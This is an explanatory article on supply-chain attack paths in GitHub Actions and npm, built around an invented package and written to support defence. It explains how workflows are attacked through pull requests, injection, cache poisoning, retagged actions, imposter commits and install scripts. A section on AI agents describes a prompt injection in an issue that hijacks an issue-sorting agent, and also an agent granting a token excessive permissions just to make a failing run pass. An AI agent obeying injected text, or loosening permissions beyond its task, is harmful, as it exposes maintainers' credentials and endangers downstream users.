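# Software supply-chain attack surfaces in CI pipelines, package publishing and release workflows

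## How code travels from a repository to its users

A software supply chain is everything that goes into making a program and delivering it to its users, including the libraries it uses, the tools that build it and the services that distribute it. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with one of these parts to reach everyone downstream. For example, an attacker can alter one library that a thousand companies install instead of attacking each company separately.

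Much of this chain is now automated. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that automatically builds, tests and often releases code when something happens in a repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts repositories, runs a CI service called GitHub Actions. It also owns npm, which is both a registry and a package manager. The registry is a public service from which people install packages of JavaScript code, and the package manager is the command-line program that fetches those packages and tracks their versions. Python has its own registry, PyPI, and GitLab and CircleCI run their own CI services, but the route from author to user is much the same everywhere.

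The example here is an invented npm package, `datewick`, a small library that turns written dates into a standard form. Two people maintain it in a public GitHub repository, and a modest number of other packages depend on it.

### From a pull request to the default branch

A user notices that `datewick` misreads 29 February and decides to fix it. She does not have write access to the repository, so she edits a fork, which is a copy under her own account. She saves the edit as a commit, which is a snapshot of the files. The version-control program Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents. She then opens a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge her commit into the default branch, the line of history from which they make releases.

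Opening the pull request triggers a workflow, which is defined in a file in the repository. On GitHub, these files live in `.github/workflows`. Each file specifies one or more jobs for the CI service to run. It also specifies the workflow's triggers, which are events such as a push, a new issue or, here, a pull request. A job is a set of steps that run on the same machine, called a runner. GitHub's own runners are virtual machines that start out clean for every run.

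`datewick`'s test workflow has one job with three steps, which fetch the code, install the dependencies (the other packages `datewick` calls) and run the tests. The first step calls an action, a reusable step that the maintainers did not write and that a workflow refers to by name and version. The version can be a tag, a branch or a commit hash. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) gives the hash as the best practice for security. A tag is a label that whoever controls the action's repository can move to different code, whereas a full commit hash always refers to the same files. Referring to an action or a dependency by an identifier that can't be moved is called pinning.

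According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, the ordinary pull-request trigger runs tests on a trial merge of the contributor's branch with the project's own. The runner therefore executes code that maintainers may not have read, including the contributor's edits, tests and any new dependencies. Maintainers want this because test results are most useful before anyone decides to merge.

GitHub guards against theft by limiting the credentials available to the job. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a workflow token, a short-lived credential for acting on that one repository. It expires when the job finishes, and on GitHub's own runners it lasts six hours at most. For a pull request from a fork, GitHub makes the token read-only and withholds the repository's secrets, credentials that the CI service stores and gives to authorised jobs. A maintainer may also have to approve the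 run if the contributor is new. Under these rules, a hostile pull request to `datewick` can waste computing time and read code that was already public. Projects that supply their own runners have less protection because those machines may persist from one job to the next, and GitHub advises that public repositories should almost never use them.

Downloading the same dependencies for every run is slow, so the test job uses a cache, a store of files that one run saves and later runs restore. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, a pull-request run can restore caches from the default branch, but only re-runs of the same pull request can restore the caches it saves. The reference was written for an edition of GitHub's server product that GitHub discontinued in July 2026.

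The tests pass. A maintainer reads the change, finds it sensible and merges it.

### From the default branch to a user's machine

The nightly release workflow starts on a schedule at two in the morning. A scheduled run always takes the latest commit on the default branch, so the leap-day fix goes out with whatever else the maintainers merged that day. If nothing has changed since the previous night, the workflow stops. Otherwise it runs two jobs.

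The build job restores the cached dependencies, builds the library and packs the result into a single compressed file. It saves that file as a build artifact, a file that a run produces and the CI service keeps. GitHub stores both caches and artifacts. GitHub's *Workflow artifacts* explains that a cache holds things a job could always download or generate again, while an artifact holds output that a person or a later job needs. `datewick` needs an artifact because its two jobs run on separate machines, and the packed file has to get from the first to the second.

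The publish job downloads the artifact and sends it to the registry. To prove to npm that it may publish `datewick`, the job uses an access token that the maintainers created some years ago and stored as a secret. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it, and `datewick`'s file includes the npm token only in the publish job. The job also has a workflow token with permission to write to the repository, because it records the new version number there.

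The cache in this set-up is a little old-fashioned. npm's sample release workflow turns caching off, with the comment "never use caching in release builds". `datewick`'s maintainers kept the cache because it saves two minutes.

The second is the stored token. It must be a kind that skips two-factor authentication (2FA), because an unattended job has no one to enter a code. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that such tokens will stop working for direct publishing in about January 2027. Unattended jobs can use trusted publishing instead. The maintainers tell npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package, and each run of that workflow identifies itself with a short-lived token, so there is no long-lived credential to store. For public packages built from public repositories on GitHub or GitLab, npm also attaches provenance, a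 signed record of the repository, commit and workflow that produced the release.

Even an automated release can require a person's approval. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced a queue that holds a release until a maintainer approves it, which npm says requires 2FA. Trusted-publishing configurations created after 3 September 2026 allow only this staged route unless the maintainers also select direct publishing, which a project needs for unattended nightly releases.

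`datewick` publishes directly, so the new version is available to everyone within moments. npm does not vet submissions and relies on users to report bad packages. The maintainer who merged the pull request was the last person to look at the change.

The next morning, a developer at another company runs `npm install` in her project. The package manager reads the project's list of dependencies and installs "everything the project needs" in a folder inside the project, as Node.js' *An introduction to the npm package manager* puts it. The list usually gives a range of acceptable versions for each package, such as 2.3 up to but not including 3.0. Last night's release of `datewick` falls within the range, so she gets it unless her project has a lockfile, which records the exact versions from an earlier installation.

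Until recently, the new package could have used an install script to run code on her machine during installation. npm ran every dependency's install scripts unless the user had turned them off. In version 12, released in July 2026, GitHub changed the default so that npm skips these scripts until the user allows them. Older versions still run them by default. With any version, the library's ordinary code runs as soon as her program loads it, with whatever access her program has.

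The machine that installs `datewick` is very often another project's runner, during that project's own nightly release, so "user's machine" is also a slightly misleading phrase.

### The agent that sorts issues

`datewick` has a third workflow, which responds to issues (bug reports or requests posted on the project's page) and isn't involved in getting the fix to users. When someone opens an issue, an AI agent reads it, runs search commands on the runner to find which part of the code it concerns, adds a label and posts a short reply. The agent holds two credentials: a workflow token that can write to issues, and a secret, which is the key to the paid language model service it uses.

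An agent of this kind is of little use without a key, so it works poorly under GitHub's policy of withholding secrets from forks. GitHub's own system for running AI agents in workflows blocks runs on pull requests from forks by default, according to GitHub's *Fork Support*. `datewick`'s maintainers, however, wrote their workflow by hand, and it starts on issues. Issues don't come from forks, so the run uses the default branch and the credentials that the maintainers gave it, no matter who wrote the issue. This makes the issue a privileged trigger, meaning that outsiders can set it off but the workflow runs with the repository's own credentials.

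| Workflow | Who can start it | Whose code or text it processes | Credentials it holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | Anyone, with a pull request from a fork; a newcomer may need approval | The contributor's code and any dependency she adds | Read-only workflow token, no secrets |
| Issue sorting | Anyone, with a new issue | The text of whoever opened the issue | Workflow token that can write to issues; key for the language model |
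| Nightly release | The schedule; no outsider | Merged code, dependencies, third-party actions, cached files | Workflow token that can write to the repository; npm token |

The release job processes a lot of material that its maintainers did not write, and an attacker could use any of it to reach the npm token, even though strangers cannot start the only workflow that holds the token. The least obvious of this material is the cache. Issue sorting and the nightly release both run on the default branch, and under the rules in the GitHub reference, runs on the same branch can share caches. The two workflows may therefore read and write the same stored files, even though one is much more exposed to strangers. This could allow cache poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered files that a more trusted workflow later reads.

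### Why attackers choose this route

A CI pipeline holds all the credentials in one place and is designed to run strangers' code several times a day. A maintainer's laptop may also hold an npm password, but it isn't designed for that use. GitHub warns that one compromised action "would have access to all secrets configured on your repository" and might be able to write to the repository as well. The first part is too broad if taken literally, because a workflow can read only the secrets its file includes. In `datewick`, a malicious action in the test job could read no repository secrets on a fork's pull request, but in the publish job it could read the npm token. Write permission makes the warning more accurate than this suggests, because an attacker who can change files on the default branch doesn't need to read the npm token right away. He can change the build script and wait for the release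 job to run it at two in the morning.

The second attraction for an attacker is that the job runs the code automatically, so nobody has to be tricked into opening a file. There may also be no visible change to catch, because, as Fares and colleagues point out, a compromised action reaches the projects that use it "without changes in the workflow file itself". A maintainer who reads every commit to `datewick` would see nothing unusual, because the change happened in someone else's repository. Using a clean virtual machine that is deleted after each run prevents an attacker from remaining on it, but also leaves investigators without a machine to examine.

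Users are likely to trust a malicious release that comes out of the real pipeline, because it has the real package name, comes from the real account and appears at about the usual time. Those who have installed `datewick` many times have no particular reason to inspect the next version, and if their dependency list allows a range of versions, they may not notice that there is a new one. Provenance records show which workflow built a package from which commit, but a package with a genuine record can still contain malicious code if the attacker added it before the build.

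All of this is worth the trouble because a single release can reach so many projects. As an invented example, suppose that 50 projects depend on `datewick` directly, each of them has 20 dependents of its own, and each of those has 5 more, with no project counted twice. Some projects require an exact version and won't pass on a new one, so suppose also that 80 per cent of the dependency links accept the release. A project two steps away then has a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of getting it, and one three steps away has a chance of about 51 per cent.

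| Distance from `datewick` | Projects | Projects open to the new release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct dependents | 50 | 40 |
| Two steps away | 50 × 20 = 1,000 | 640 |
| Three steps away | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 | 2,560 |
| Total | 6,050 | 3,240 |

If the bad version stays up for a few hours and a tenth of the open projects do a fresh installation in that time, one stolen token puts the bad version into 324 projects. Dependents overlap a lot in real networks, which lowers the number of distinct projects, and lockfiles lower the share that picks up a new version quickly. But popular packages have far more than 50 direct dependents. Whatever numbers are used, nearly all of the exposed projects are indirect dependents. Of the 6,050 here, 6,000 never listed `datewick` as a dependency, and their developers may never have heard of it.

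Compromised actions spread harm in the same way. Fares and colleagues report that when an attacker altered one popular action in March 2025, the damage extended to tens of thousands of workflows that had not pinned it.

### Where AI agents come in

An agent with repository access is an AI system that can read a repository and run commands, change files or open pull requests in it. `datewick`'s issue sorter is one because it can run commands on the runner, even though its job is only to add labels. A coding assistant on a maintainer's laptop is another, and it usually has broader access because it works with the files and logins of the person who started it.

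Such an agent can be involved in an attack in four ways. It can read hostile text, such as an issue containing a prompt injection (text written so that an agent reading it takes it as an instruction). It can install a bad package, because it picks dependencies and runs the package manager as part of ordinary work, often with nobody checking the name. It can make a risky configuration change with no attacker present, for instance by giving a workflow token excessive permissions to get a failing run to pass. Or it can be the attacker, searching repositories for weak workflows and exploiting them, either because a person told it to or in pursuit of some other task.

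## Weaknesses in CI workflows

Most weaknesses in CI workflows are ordinary configuration choices, such as a trigger, a permission or a version number, and many are harmless until two or three occur together. Fares and colleagues classified these weaknesses using the rules of nine open-source scanners, programs that read workflow files and flag risky patterns. They grouped the 83 rules by purpose into ten classes and asked each scanner's lead maintainer to check the result. Five of the nine replied, and all five accepted the grouping.

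| Weakness class | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Artifact integrity | A job uses a stored or downloaded file without checking that nobody has altered it |
| Control flow | A condition that should restrict a job lets it run anyway |
| Excessive permission | A token or job can do more than its task needs |
| GitHub runner compatibility | The workflow relies on something outdated or unrecognised, so jobs fail or don't run, possibly including security checks |
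| Hardening gap | The workflow runs no security checks, such as a scan for leaked secrets |
| Injection | The workflow puts outside text where a shell or script will execute it |
| Known vulnerable component | The workflow calls an action with a published security flaw |
| Privileged trigger | Outsiders can start the workflow and give it input, and it runs with the repository's own credentials |
| Secrets exposure | Secrets reach logs, steps or other workflows that don't need them |
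| Unpinned dependency | The workflow refers to an action or dependency by a name that someone can point at different code |

The classes of weakness differ widely in severity. A hardening gap only means that a check is missing, and an attacker still needs another way in. A control-flow weakness can remove a safeguard completely and is hard to spot by reading the workflow. In the repository of free-programming-books, a popular list of free books, a multi-line condition evaluated to the string "true" or "false". GitHub treats any non-empty string as true, so the job always ran.

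The list also has gaps because it comes from tools that read workflow files. For example, it has no class for what an earlier job may have left on the runner. Weaknesses from five of its classes can combine to give an outsider a path to a release: privileged triggers, injection, excessive permissions, unpinned dependencies and artifact integrity.

### Privileged triggers

GitHub has two similar triggers for pull requests. `datewick`'s tests use `pull_request`, which runs the workflow file from the trial merge. A contributor can therefore edit the workflow as well as the code, so GitHub withholds credentials. `pull_request_target` runs the workflow file from the default branch. Because a contributor can't change that file, GitHub gives the job access to secrets and a workflow token that may be able to write to the repository. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the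 trigger is useful for chores such as labelling pull requests from forks, and by default it runs none of the fork's code.

| Trigger | Event that starts it | Source of the workflow file | Credentials when an outsider starts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `pull_request` | A pull request | The trial merge, which the contributor can edit | Read-only workflow token, no secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | A pull request | Default branch | Workflow token that may be able to write; secrets |
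| `issues`, `issue_comment` | An issue or a comment | Default branch | Workflow token that may be able to write; secrets |
| `workflow_run` | The end of another workflow's run | Default branch | Workflow token that may be able to write; secrets |

Suppose `datewick`'s maintainers want the test job to comment on each pull request with a coverage report, which lists the lines of code that the tests exercise. A read-only token can't post comments, so one of them changes the trigger to `pull_request_target`. The comments appear, but the job is now testing the default branch instead of the contributor's change. She fixes this by telling the checkout step, the action that fetches the code, to fetch the contributor's commit. The tests work again, and the repository has a serious hole:

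1. An outsider opens a pull request from a fork in which he has altered the test script.
2. GitHub starts the maintainers' own workflow file, with the repository's credentials.
3. The checkout step copies the outsider's files to the runner. None of his code has run yet.
4. The next step installs the dependencies or runs the tests, and so executes commands from those files.
5. His commands can use every credential that the job can reach.

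Security researchers call this a "pwn request". An install command or a configuration file can execute the contributor's code even when no step appears to run it. Current versions of the checkout action block fetching a fork's code in this way unless the workflow's author opts out (GitHub, 2026). However, a workflow can still fetch the same commit with a plain Git command, and the block doesn't cover workflows triggered by comments.

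Attackers often get in through comments, because many projects have a bot that runs the tests when someone writes `/test` under a pull request. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, say such bots carry the same risk as `pull_request_target`. They don't blame maintainers for these mistakes, since the unsafe version of a workflow differs from the safe one by a single line.

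A privileged trigger is not a hole by itself. An outsider can do damage only when three conditions hold in the same job:

- The job takes input that an outsider controls, such as code, a title or a stored file.
- Something in the job executes that input or obeys it, such as a shell, a build tool or an AI agent.
- A credential is within reach, such as a secret, a token that can write, or permission to save files in a shared cache.

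`datewick`'s ordinary test job takes outside input and executes it, but has no credential worth stealing. A labelling workflow on `pull_request_target` takes outside input and has a credential, but is safe as long as it executes nothing from the pull request. The issue sorter has met all three conditions since it was installed, because it takes outside input, holds credentials and has to act on the issues it reads. The damage is limited because neither credential can be used to change the code or publish anything, though an attacker could run up a bill with the language model key.

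According to GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's approval rule for new contributors doesn't apply to `pull_request_target` or to comment triggers. Some projects add their own approval step, where the workflow waits for a maintainer to add a label or a comment. This fails if the workflow fetches the contributor's branch by name, because the contributor can push a new commit after the maintainer has reviewed the old one. Checking that the commenter is a maintainer doesn't help, since the approval is genuine. The Lab recommends labels over comments because a label event includes the hash of the pull request's latest commit, so the workflow can fetch exactly that commit. The maintainer should still check that it is the commit they reviewed.

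The same design exists outside GitHub. Forgejo, open-source software for self-hosting repositories, has a CI service modelled on GitHub Actions. *Support pull_request_target event* (Zettat123, 2023), a change in Forgejo's history, added this trigger. It treats the workflow file as trusted because the file comes from the base branch, the one the contributor wants to merge into, so the run can read secrets and needs no approval. This is reasonable for the workflow file, but it does not cover whatever the workflow fetches next.

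Until December 2025, GitHub's version also took the workflow file from the base branch. An outsider could aim a pull request at an old release branch whose workflow still had a flaw that the maintainers had fixed elsewhere. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found flaws of this kind on 47.3 per cent of the release branches it audited. GitHub now always takes the file from the default branch (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). It also scheduled a default block on the trigger in public repositories for 2 December 2026. The block doesn't extend to the server edition that companies run themselves (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026), and it doesn't affect Forgejo.

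### Injection

An outsider doesn't need to supply code if the workflow turns his words into code. A workflow file can contain placeholders for details of the event, such as the title of an issue. GitHub fills these in before it starts the shell, the program that carries out the commands. When a placeholder sits inside a command, the sequence is as follows:

1. The outsider chooses a title and opens the issue.
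2. GitHub copies the title into the text of the script, in place of the placeholder.
3. The shell reads the finished script, in which nothing marks where the maintainer's text ends and the outsider's begins.
4. If the title contains characters that have a special meaning in the shell, part of it runs as a command.

For example, `datewick`'s issue workflow might print each new title in its log before the agent starts. There is an unsafe and a safe way to write this step:

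```yaml
# Unsafe: the title becomes part of the script
- run: echo "New issue: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"

# Safe: the script contains only the name of a variable
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
  run: echo "New issue: $TITLE"
```

In the safe form, GitHub stores the title in an environment variable, a named value that the shell receives separately from the script, so the script is the same whatever the title contains. GitHub's *Secure use* lists this as the preferred form for short scripts, and recommends passing the value to an action as an argument where possible.

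Fares and colleagues include quoting among the remedies. Quoting the variable is useful because it stops the shell from splitting the title into separate words. Quotation marks around the placeholder, as in the unsafe form above, give no protection because an outsider can put a closing quotation mark in the title. Descriptions, comments and branch names need the same care because they are also free text. A pull request's number is harmless because GitHub assigns it.

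The risk of injection also depends on what triggers the workflow. Fares and colleagues take their example from React Native, Meta's framework for building mobile apps, where the risky value comes from a form that someone fills in when starting the workflow by hand. Only people with write access can do that, so an outsider would need to exploit another weakness first. When the value comes from a public comment, one crafted comment can be enough. Fiedler and Larson trace a malicious April 2026 release of the Python package elementary-data to such a comment.

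Putting the issue title in a shell variable doesn't protect the AI agent. The agent has to read the title to do its job, and a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing like a shell variable to keep them reliably apart. `datewick`'s maintainers can limit whose issues start the agent and what its credentials allow, but they can't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in an issue.

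### Excessive token permissions

What an attacker can do from a hijacked job depends largely on the permissions of its workflow token. A `permissions` block in the workflow file sets these for the whole workflow or for a single job. Without one, the token gets the repository's default permissions, which may be read-only or may include write access to nearly everything in the repository. A scanner can't determine these defaults from the workflow file, which is one reason *github actions security in python packages* (2026) presents its counts of risky workflows as upper bounds.

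`datewick`'s issue sorter needs to read the code and write to issues, so its block is short:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
```

GitHub sets every permission that such a block leaves out to none. The coverage job from the earlier example would need only permission to write to pull requests. Suppose the maintainers leave out the block and the default allows writing, so the job can also change the repository's files. An outsider who gets code into that job can go on to a release as follows:

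1. His code takes the workflow token from the job.
2. He uses it to commit a small change to the build script on the default branch.
3. The nightly release picks up that commit and runs his build script.
4. The publish job sends the altered package to npm.

The attacker never sees the npm token, and the coverage workflow doesn't mention it. A project that releases on every push would have some protection, because GitHub doesn't start other push workflows for a push made with a workflow token. A scheduled release lacks this protection because it runs at its usual time no matter who made the last commit. The maintainers could require a review for every change to the default branch, but `datewick`'s release job writes the new version number there each night, so they would first have to change how it does that.

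Ma and colleagues point out that the checkout action writes the token to the runner's disk unless the workflow file sets `persist-credentials: false`. Git commands in later steps may need it there, but any other step in the job can read it too, including a third-party action that the maintainers never meant to give a token. A workflow can also publish the token by accident. *Audit Rules*, part of the documentation for the scanner zizmor, gives the example of a step that uploads the whole project folder as an artifact, with the credential still in its Git configuration. An exposed token works only until the job ends.

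All the steps in a job share one machine, so restricting a credential to one step does little to protect it. Any action that `datewick`'s publish job calls can probably get both the npm token and the job's workflow token. Recording the version number in a separate job would leave each job with only one of these tokens. A workflow normally names the secrets it uses, but the line `secrets: inherit` passes all its secrets to another workflow. Fares and colleagues found this line in the build workflow of Next.js, a widely used web framework.

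### Movable references and imposter commits

`datewick`'s publish job calls a small third-party action that writes the release notes. The workflow refers to it by the tag `v2`. Authors of actions often move such a tag on purpose, so that everyone who uses `v2` gets the latest fixes without editing a file. An attacker can use the same convenience:

1. He gains write access to the action's repository, perhaps through a weak workflow there.
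2. He points the existing tag `v2` at a commit that contains malicious code.
3. At the next nightly release, GitHub looks up `v2` and downloads the new commit.
4. The malicious code runs in `datewick`'s publish job, next to the npm token.

Attackers can use weaknesses in one project to compromise another. Fiedler and Larson trace the malicious March 2026 releases of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models, to a `pull_request_target` workflow at Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM depended on.

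Pinning the action to a full commit hash stops this. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) adds that hash-pinning would protect users even if someone broke into the hosting service. But the hash covers only the files in the action's own repository. If those files call a second action by its tag, or download a program when they run, the second action or the program can still change.

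Pinning also keeps fixes from arriving automatically. GitHub planned to deliver its safer checkout action to existing users in July 2026 by moving the version tags, but workflows that had pinned a hash had to upgrade separately. Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies, doesn't send alerts about vulnerable actions that a workflow has pinned by hash. Without a routine for updates, a project that pins its dependencies will slowly accumulate components with known vulnerabilities.

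A hash also doesn't establish who wrote the code. GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its forks together, so anyone can use the parent repository's name to fetch a commit that exists only in a fork, known as an imposter commit. An attacker could fork the release-notes action, add malicious code to the fork, and send `datewick` a pull request that appears to update the pinned version. The changed line would have the real action's name followed by a new 40-character hash, and a reviewer who checks the name would find it correct. After the merge, `datewick` would run code that the action's maintainers never accepted, and would keep running it until someone changed the pin.

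The *Secure use* page tells users to verify that a hash comes from the action's repository and not from a fork, which they can do by opening the commit on GitHub and checking that it belongs to one of the repository's own branches or tags. A user commenting on *What's coming to our GitHub Actions 2026 security roadmap* objected that this check is easy to miss and that GitHub doesn't do it for them. The objection seems fair, since few people can tell where a hash comes from by looking at it.

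### Caches and artifacts

Stored files can carry an attack from a job with few privileges to one with many. Each cache entry has a key, usually one that the workflow computes from the lockfile, and a job that asks for the same key later gets the stored files. Until June 2026, the cache that `datewick`'s issue sorter shares with the nightly release was open to poisoning:

1. An outsider opens an issue with a prompt injection that leads the agent to run commands of his choice.
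2. Those commands save an altered copy of the dependencies under the key that the release will use.
3. The run ends, its token expires and GitHub deletes the runner, but the cache entry remains.
4. That night, the build job restores the altered files and runs them.

A risky workflow can poison the build cache even if its token has no permissions. GitHub Security Lab gave this warning to some maintainers who had removed every permission from such a workflow and believed it was harmless. In the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, a poisoned build cache led to malicious releases on PyPI.

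GitHub has since closed the most direct route on its own site. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), workflows that outsiders can start now get read-only access to the default branch's cache, so `datewick`'s issue sorter can restore the dependencies but can't replace them unless the maintainers opt out. Workflows that start on a push or a schedule can still write to the cache, and they run a lot of code that the maintainers didn't write. If `datewick` also ran its tests every night, a malicious dependency in that job could plant files for the release, even if the job held no secrets. Restoring a cache in the build job is therefore still a risk, though a smaller one than before.

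Artifacts raise a similar problem in an otherwise good design. The safe way to post `datewick`'s coverage report is to split the work between two workflows. The first runs the contributor's code on `pull_request`, without useful credentials, and uploads the report as an artifact. The second starts on `workflow_run` when the first has finished, downloads the report, and posts the comment. This keeps the contributor's code away from the credentials, but the contributor still controls the artifact's contents.

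If the second workflow unpacks the artifact into the project folder, a file in it can overwrite a script that the next step runs. Unpacking into a temporary folder prevents this. The artifact also has to identify the pull request it belongs to, and copying that value straight into a command reintroduces an injection weakness. GitHub Security Lab advises checking such values first, for instance by confirming that an expected number is a number.

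Outsiders can also start a privileged `workflow_run` workflow that is attached to a project's release workflow. A pull request can edit the release workflow's file so that it runs on pull requests, and when that run ends, it triggers the privileged workflow, which has access to secrets that the first run lacked. Some maintainers assumed this setup was safe because outsiders can't make a release. GitHub Security Lab found projects, including Cloudflare's toolkit for its Workers service, that tried to prevent the attack by checking which organisation owned the repository. That check always passes, because `workflow_run` always runs in the project's own repository. A useful check has to look at which event started the earlier run.

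`datewick`'s release also passes the packed library from one job to another as an artifact. Fares and colleagues count it as a weakness when a job downloads such a file without verifying a checksum or signature. A checksum would catch a change made between the two jobs, but it wouldn't help if the attacker already controlled the build job, because that job would compute the checksum from the altered file.

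### Runners that persist

The limits on pull requests from forks assume that nothing survives the run, which is true of GitHub's own runners. A self-hosted runner, which the project supplies, may instead be an ordinary server that takes one job after another. If `datewick` used one server for both its tests and its releases, a read-only token would be little protection:

1. An outsider opens a pull request, and the server runs his code without any secrets.
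2. The code leaves a program running in the background, or alters a tool that later jobs use.
3. The job ends, and the server waits for the next one.
4. The nightly release starts on the same server, and the program reads the npm token when it arrives.

Requiring approval for newcomers may delay this but doesn't prevent it, because someone may no longer need approval after one accepted correction. The server may also hold things that aren't listed in any workflow file, such as keys for logging in to other machines, or have access to a company's internal network. Organisations often share runners among several repositories, and a hostile pull request to the least important project can then affect all the others.

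GitHub warns that even if a project deletes the machine after every job, an ordinary self-hosted runner may take more than one job before it is deleted. GitHub also offers "just-in-time" runners, which accept at most one job, but the project still has to make sure that the underlying hardware starts clean. Forgejo doesn't come with hosted machines, so whoever installs it has to make these decisions for every project on the server.

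### From an account to the npm token

The following graph shows how anyone with a GitHub account might reach `datewick`'s publishing credential. Repeated names refer to the same node, and the letters mark the edges to cut.

```
anyone with an account
 |
 |-- pull request --[A]--> default branch --> build job
 |-- pull request --> coverage job --[B]--> default branch --> build job
 |-- issue --> sorting agent --> shared cache --[C]--> build job
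 |-- action's repository --> version tag --[D]--> publish job
 |-- fork of an action --> imposter commit --[E]--> publish job
 |-- pull request --> test job --> reused server --[F]--> publish job

build job --> packed library --> publish job --> npm token
```

| Edge | What cuts it | Is the path open in `datewick`? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: pull request to default branch | A maintainer who reads the change and refuses it | Yes, as in any project that accepts contributions |
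| B: coverage job to default branch | A workflow token that can't write to the repository's files | Only if the maintainers move the tests to `pull_request_target` and fetch the fork's code |
| C: shared cache to build job | A release build that restores no cache | Not from an issue since June 2026, unless the maintainers opt out |
| D: version tag to publish job | A full commit hash in place of the tag | Yes |
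| E: imposter commit to publish job | A check that the hash belongs to the action's own repository | Only if a maintainer merges the new hash |
| F: reused server to publish job | A fresh runner for every job | No, because `datewick` uses GitHub's runners |

Most of these cuts take a line or two in a workflow file. Edge A can't be cut this way because `datewick` has to keep merging other people's changes, so whether an attacker can use that path depends on how carefully two volunteers review them.

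All six paths end with the edge from the publish job to the npm token, so cutting that edge alone would block them all. Trusted publishing removes the stored token, so an attacker can't steal it and use it months later, but it doesn't fully cut the edge because the publish job can still publish. An attacker on paths A, B or C doesn't need to read a credential, because he alters the library and the publish job sends it to npm. Holding each release until a maintainer approves it would cut the edge, provided that she examines the package and not just the version number.

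## Weaknesses in package installation and publication

An attacker can reach `datewick`'s users without exploiting a flaw in its workflows. If he has a maintainer's login or token, he can publish a release from his own computer. He can also put malicious code in a package that `datewick` installs every night, or give his own package a name that developers are likely to type by mistake.

### Version ranges and lockfiles

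A JavaScript project lists its dependencies in a file called `package.json`. If a developer adds `datewick` when the newest version is 2.3.0, npm writes the entry as `^2.3.0`. The caret, which is the default prefix according to npm's *Config*, accepts any later version below 3.0.0. A tilde would accept only later versions that begin with 2.3. Both symbols rely on the convention that publishers raise the first number when a release might break existing programs, the second for new features and the third for fixes. Nothing forces publishers to follow it. An attacker with `datewick`'s npm token could publish malicious code as version 2.3.1, and both the caret and the tilde would accept it.

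Suppose a company adds `datewick` to `rotaboard`, its staff-scheduling app, on a Monday, and an attacker publishes a bad version the next day.

| Day | Event | Fresh installation without a lockfile | Installation from Monday's lockfile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | The newest version is 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 |
| Tuesday | The attacker publishes 2.3.1 | 2.3.1 (malicious) | 2.3.0 |
| Wednesday | The maintainers remove 2.3.1 and publish 2.3.2 | 2.3.2 | 2.3.0 |

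Without a lockfile, `rotaboard`'s own files are the same on all three days, so its history doesn't record the bad version. npm now scans new packages for malware before making them available, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), so it might stop version 2.3.1 before anyone can install it, though a scan can miss malware.

A lockfile entry contains a package's exact version, the address it came from and a hash of the downloaded file, according to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation. npm can use the hash to check that later installations receive the same file. The command `npm ci`, which is meant for automated jobs, installs exactly what the lockfile lists. If the lockfile and `package.json` don't match, `npm ci` stops with an error, whereas `npm install` would update the lockfile.

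A lockfile applies only to the project it belongs to, so any lockfile in `datewick` doesn't protect `rotaboard`. Instead, `rotaboard` gets versions of `datewick`'s dependencies from the ranges that `datewick` declares. Authors used to be able to ship a locked dependency list inside a package, but npm 12 ignores it.

The hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone created the lockfile entry. If a `rotaboard` developer updates her dependencies on Tuesday, the lockfile will record 2.3.1 with a correct hash, and `npm ci` will install the malicious version for all her colleagues. Lockfiles can also run to thousands of lines, which few reviewers read. A pull request could change a package's address and hash together, and the check would pass because the new hash matches the new file. npm 12 makes this harder because by default it refuses downloads from hosts other than the registry's.

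### Code that runs during installation

An install script runs during installation even if the program never uses the package. Some popular packages need one, for example to compile a component for the user's machine. GitHub reports that attackers use install scripts to steal credentials immediately, without waiting for someone to run the program. The script can steal any credentials it can access in a CI job or on a developer's laptop.

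According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm also ran a compiler automatically for any package that contained a `binding.gyp` file, even if the package listed no install script. Checking `package.json` for scripts therefore doesn't find every package that runs code during installation.

npm 12 blocks both kinds of code until the project approves the package, and keeps the approvals in `package.json`. By default, each approval covers only the version that the developer reviewed. She can also approve a package by name alone, in which case npm will run the scripts of every future version, including one that an attacker publishes. A single command approves every waiting script at once, which is convenient when an installation has just failed and the list is long.

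A project can also install a dependency from a Git repository. If the entry doesn't specify a commit or version, npm takes the latest commit on the default branch, according to npm's *package.json*. Every push to that branch is then effectively a release, so an attacker who can write to the repository needs no registry credentials. npm may have to build the package first by copying the repository, installing all its dependencies and running its build scripts.

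Even when a user had told npm to ignore scripts, a settings file in a Git dependency's repository could make npm run a different program in place of Git. GitHub closed this route in npm 12, which refuses Git dependencies unless the user allows them. The same default applies to packages downloaded from arbitrary web addresses, where whoever controls the server can replace the file. Either kind of dependency may be listed several levels down, in a package the developer has never heard of.

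### Installation settings in the repository

Many of these protections depend on settings in `.npmrc`, a file that a project can keep in its repository. npm also reads settings from the command line, environment variables and the user's own `.npmrc`. The project's file overrides the user's, so a developer with strict settings on her laptop can lose them when she works on a project with looser ones.

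| File | Setting | Possible effect of an edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `.npmrc` | Registry address | npm downloads packages from a different server |
| `.npmrc` | Permission for Git or web dependencies | npm accepts code that never went through the registry |
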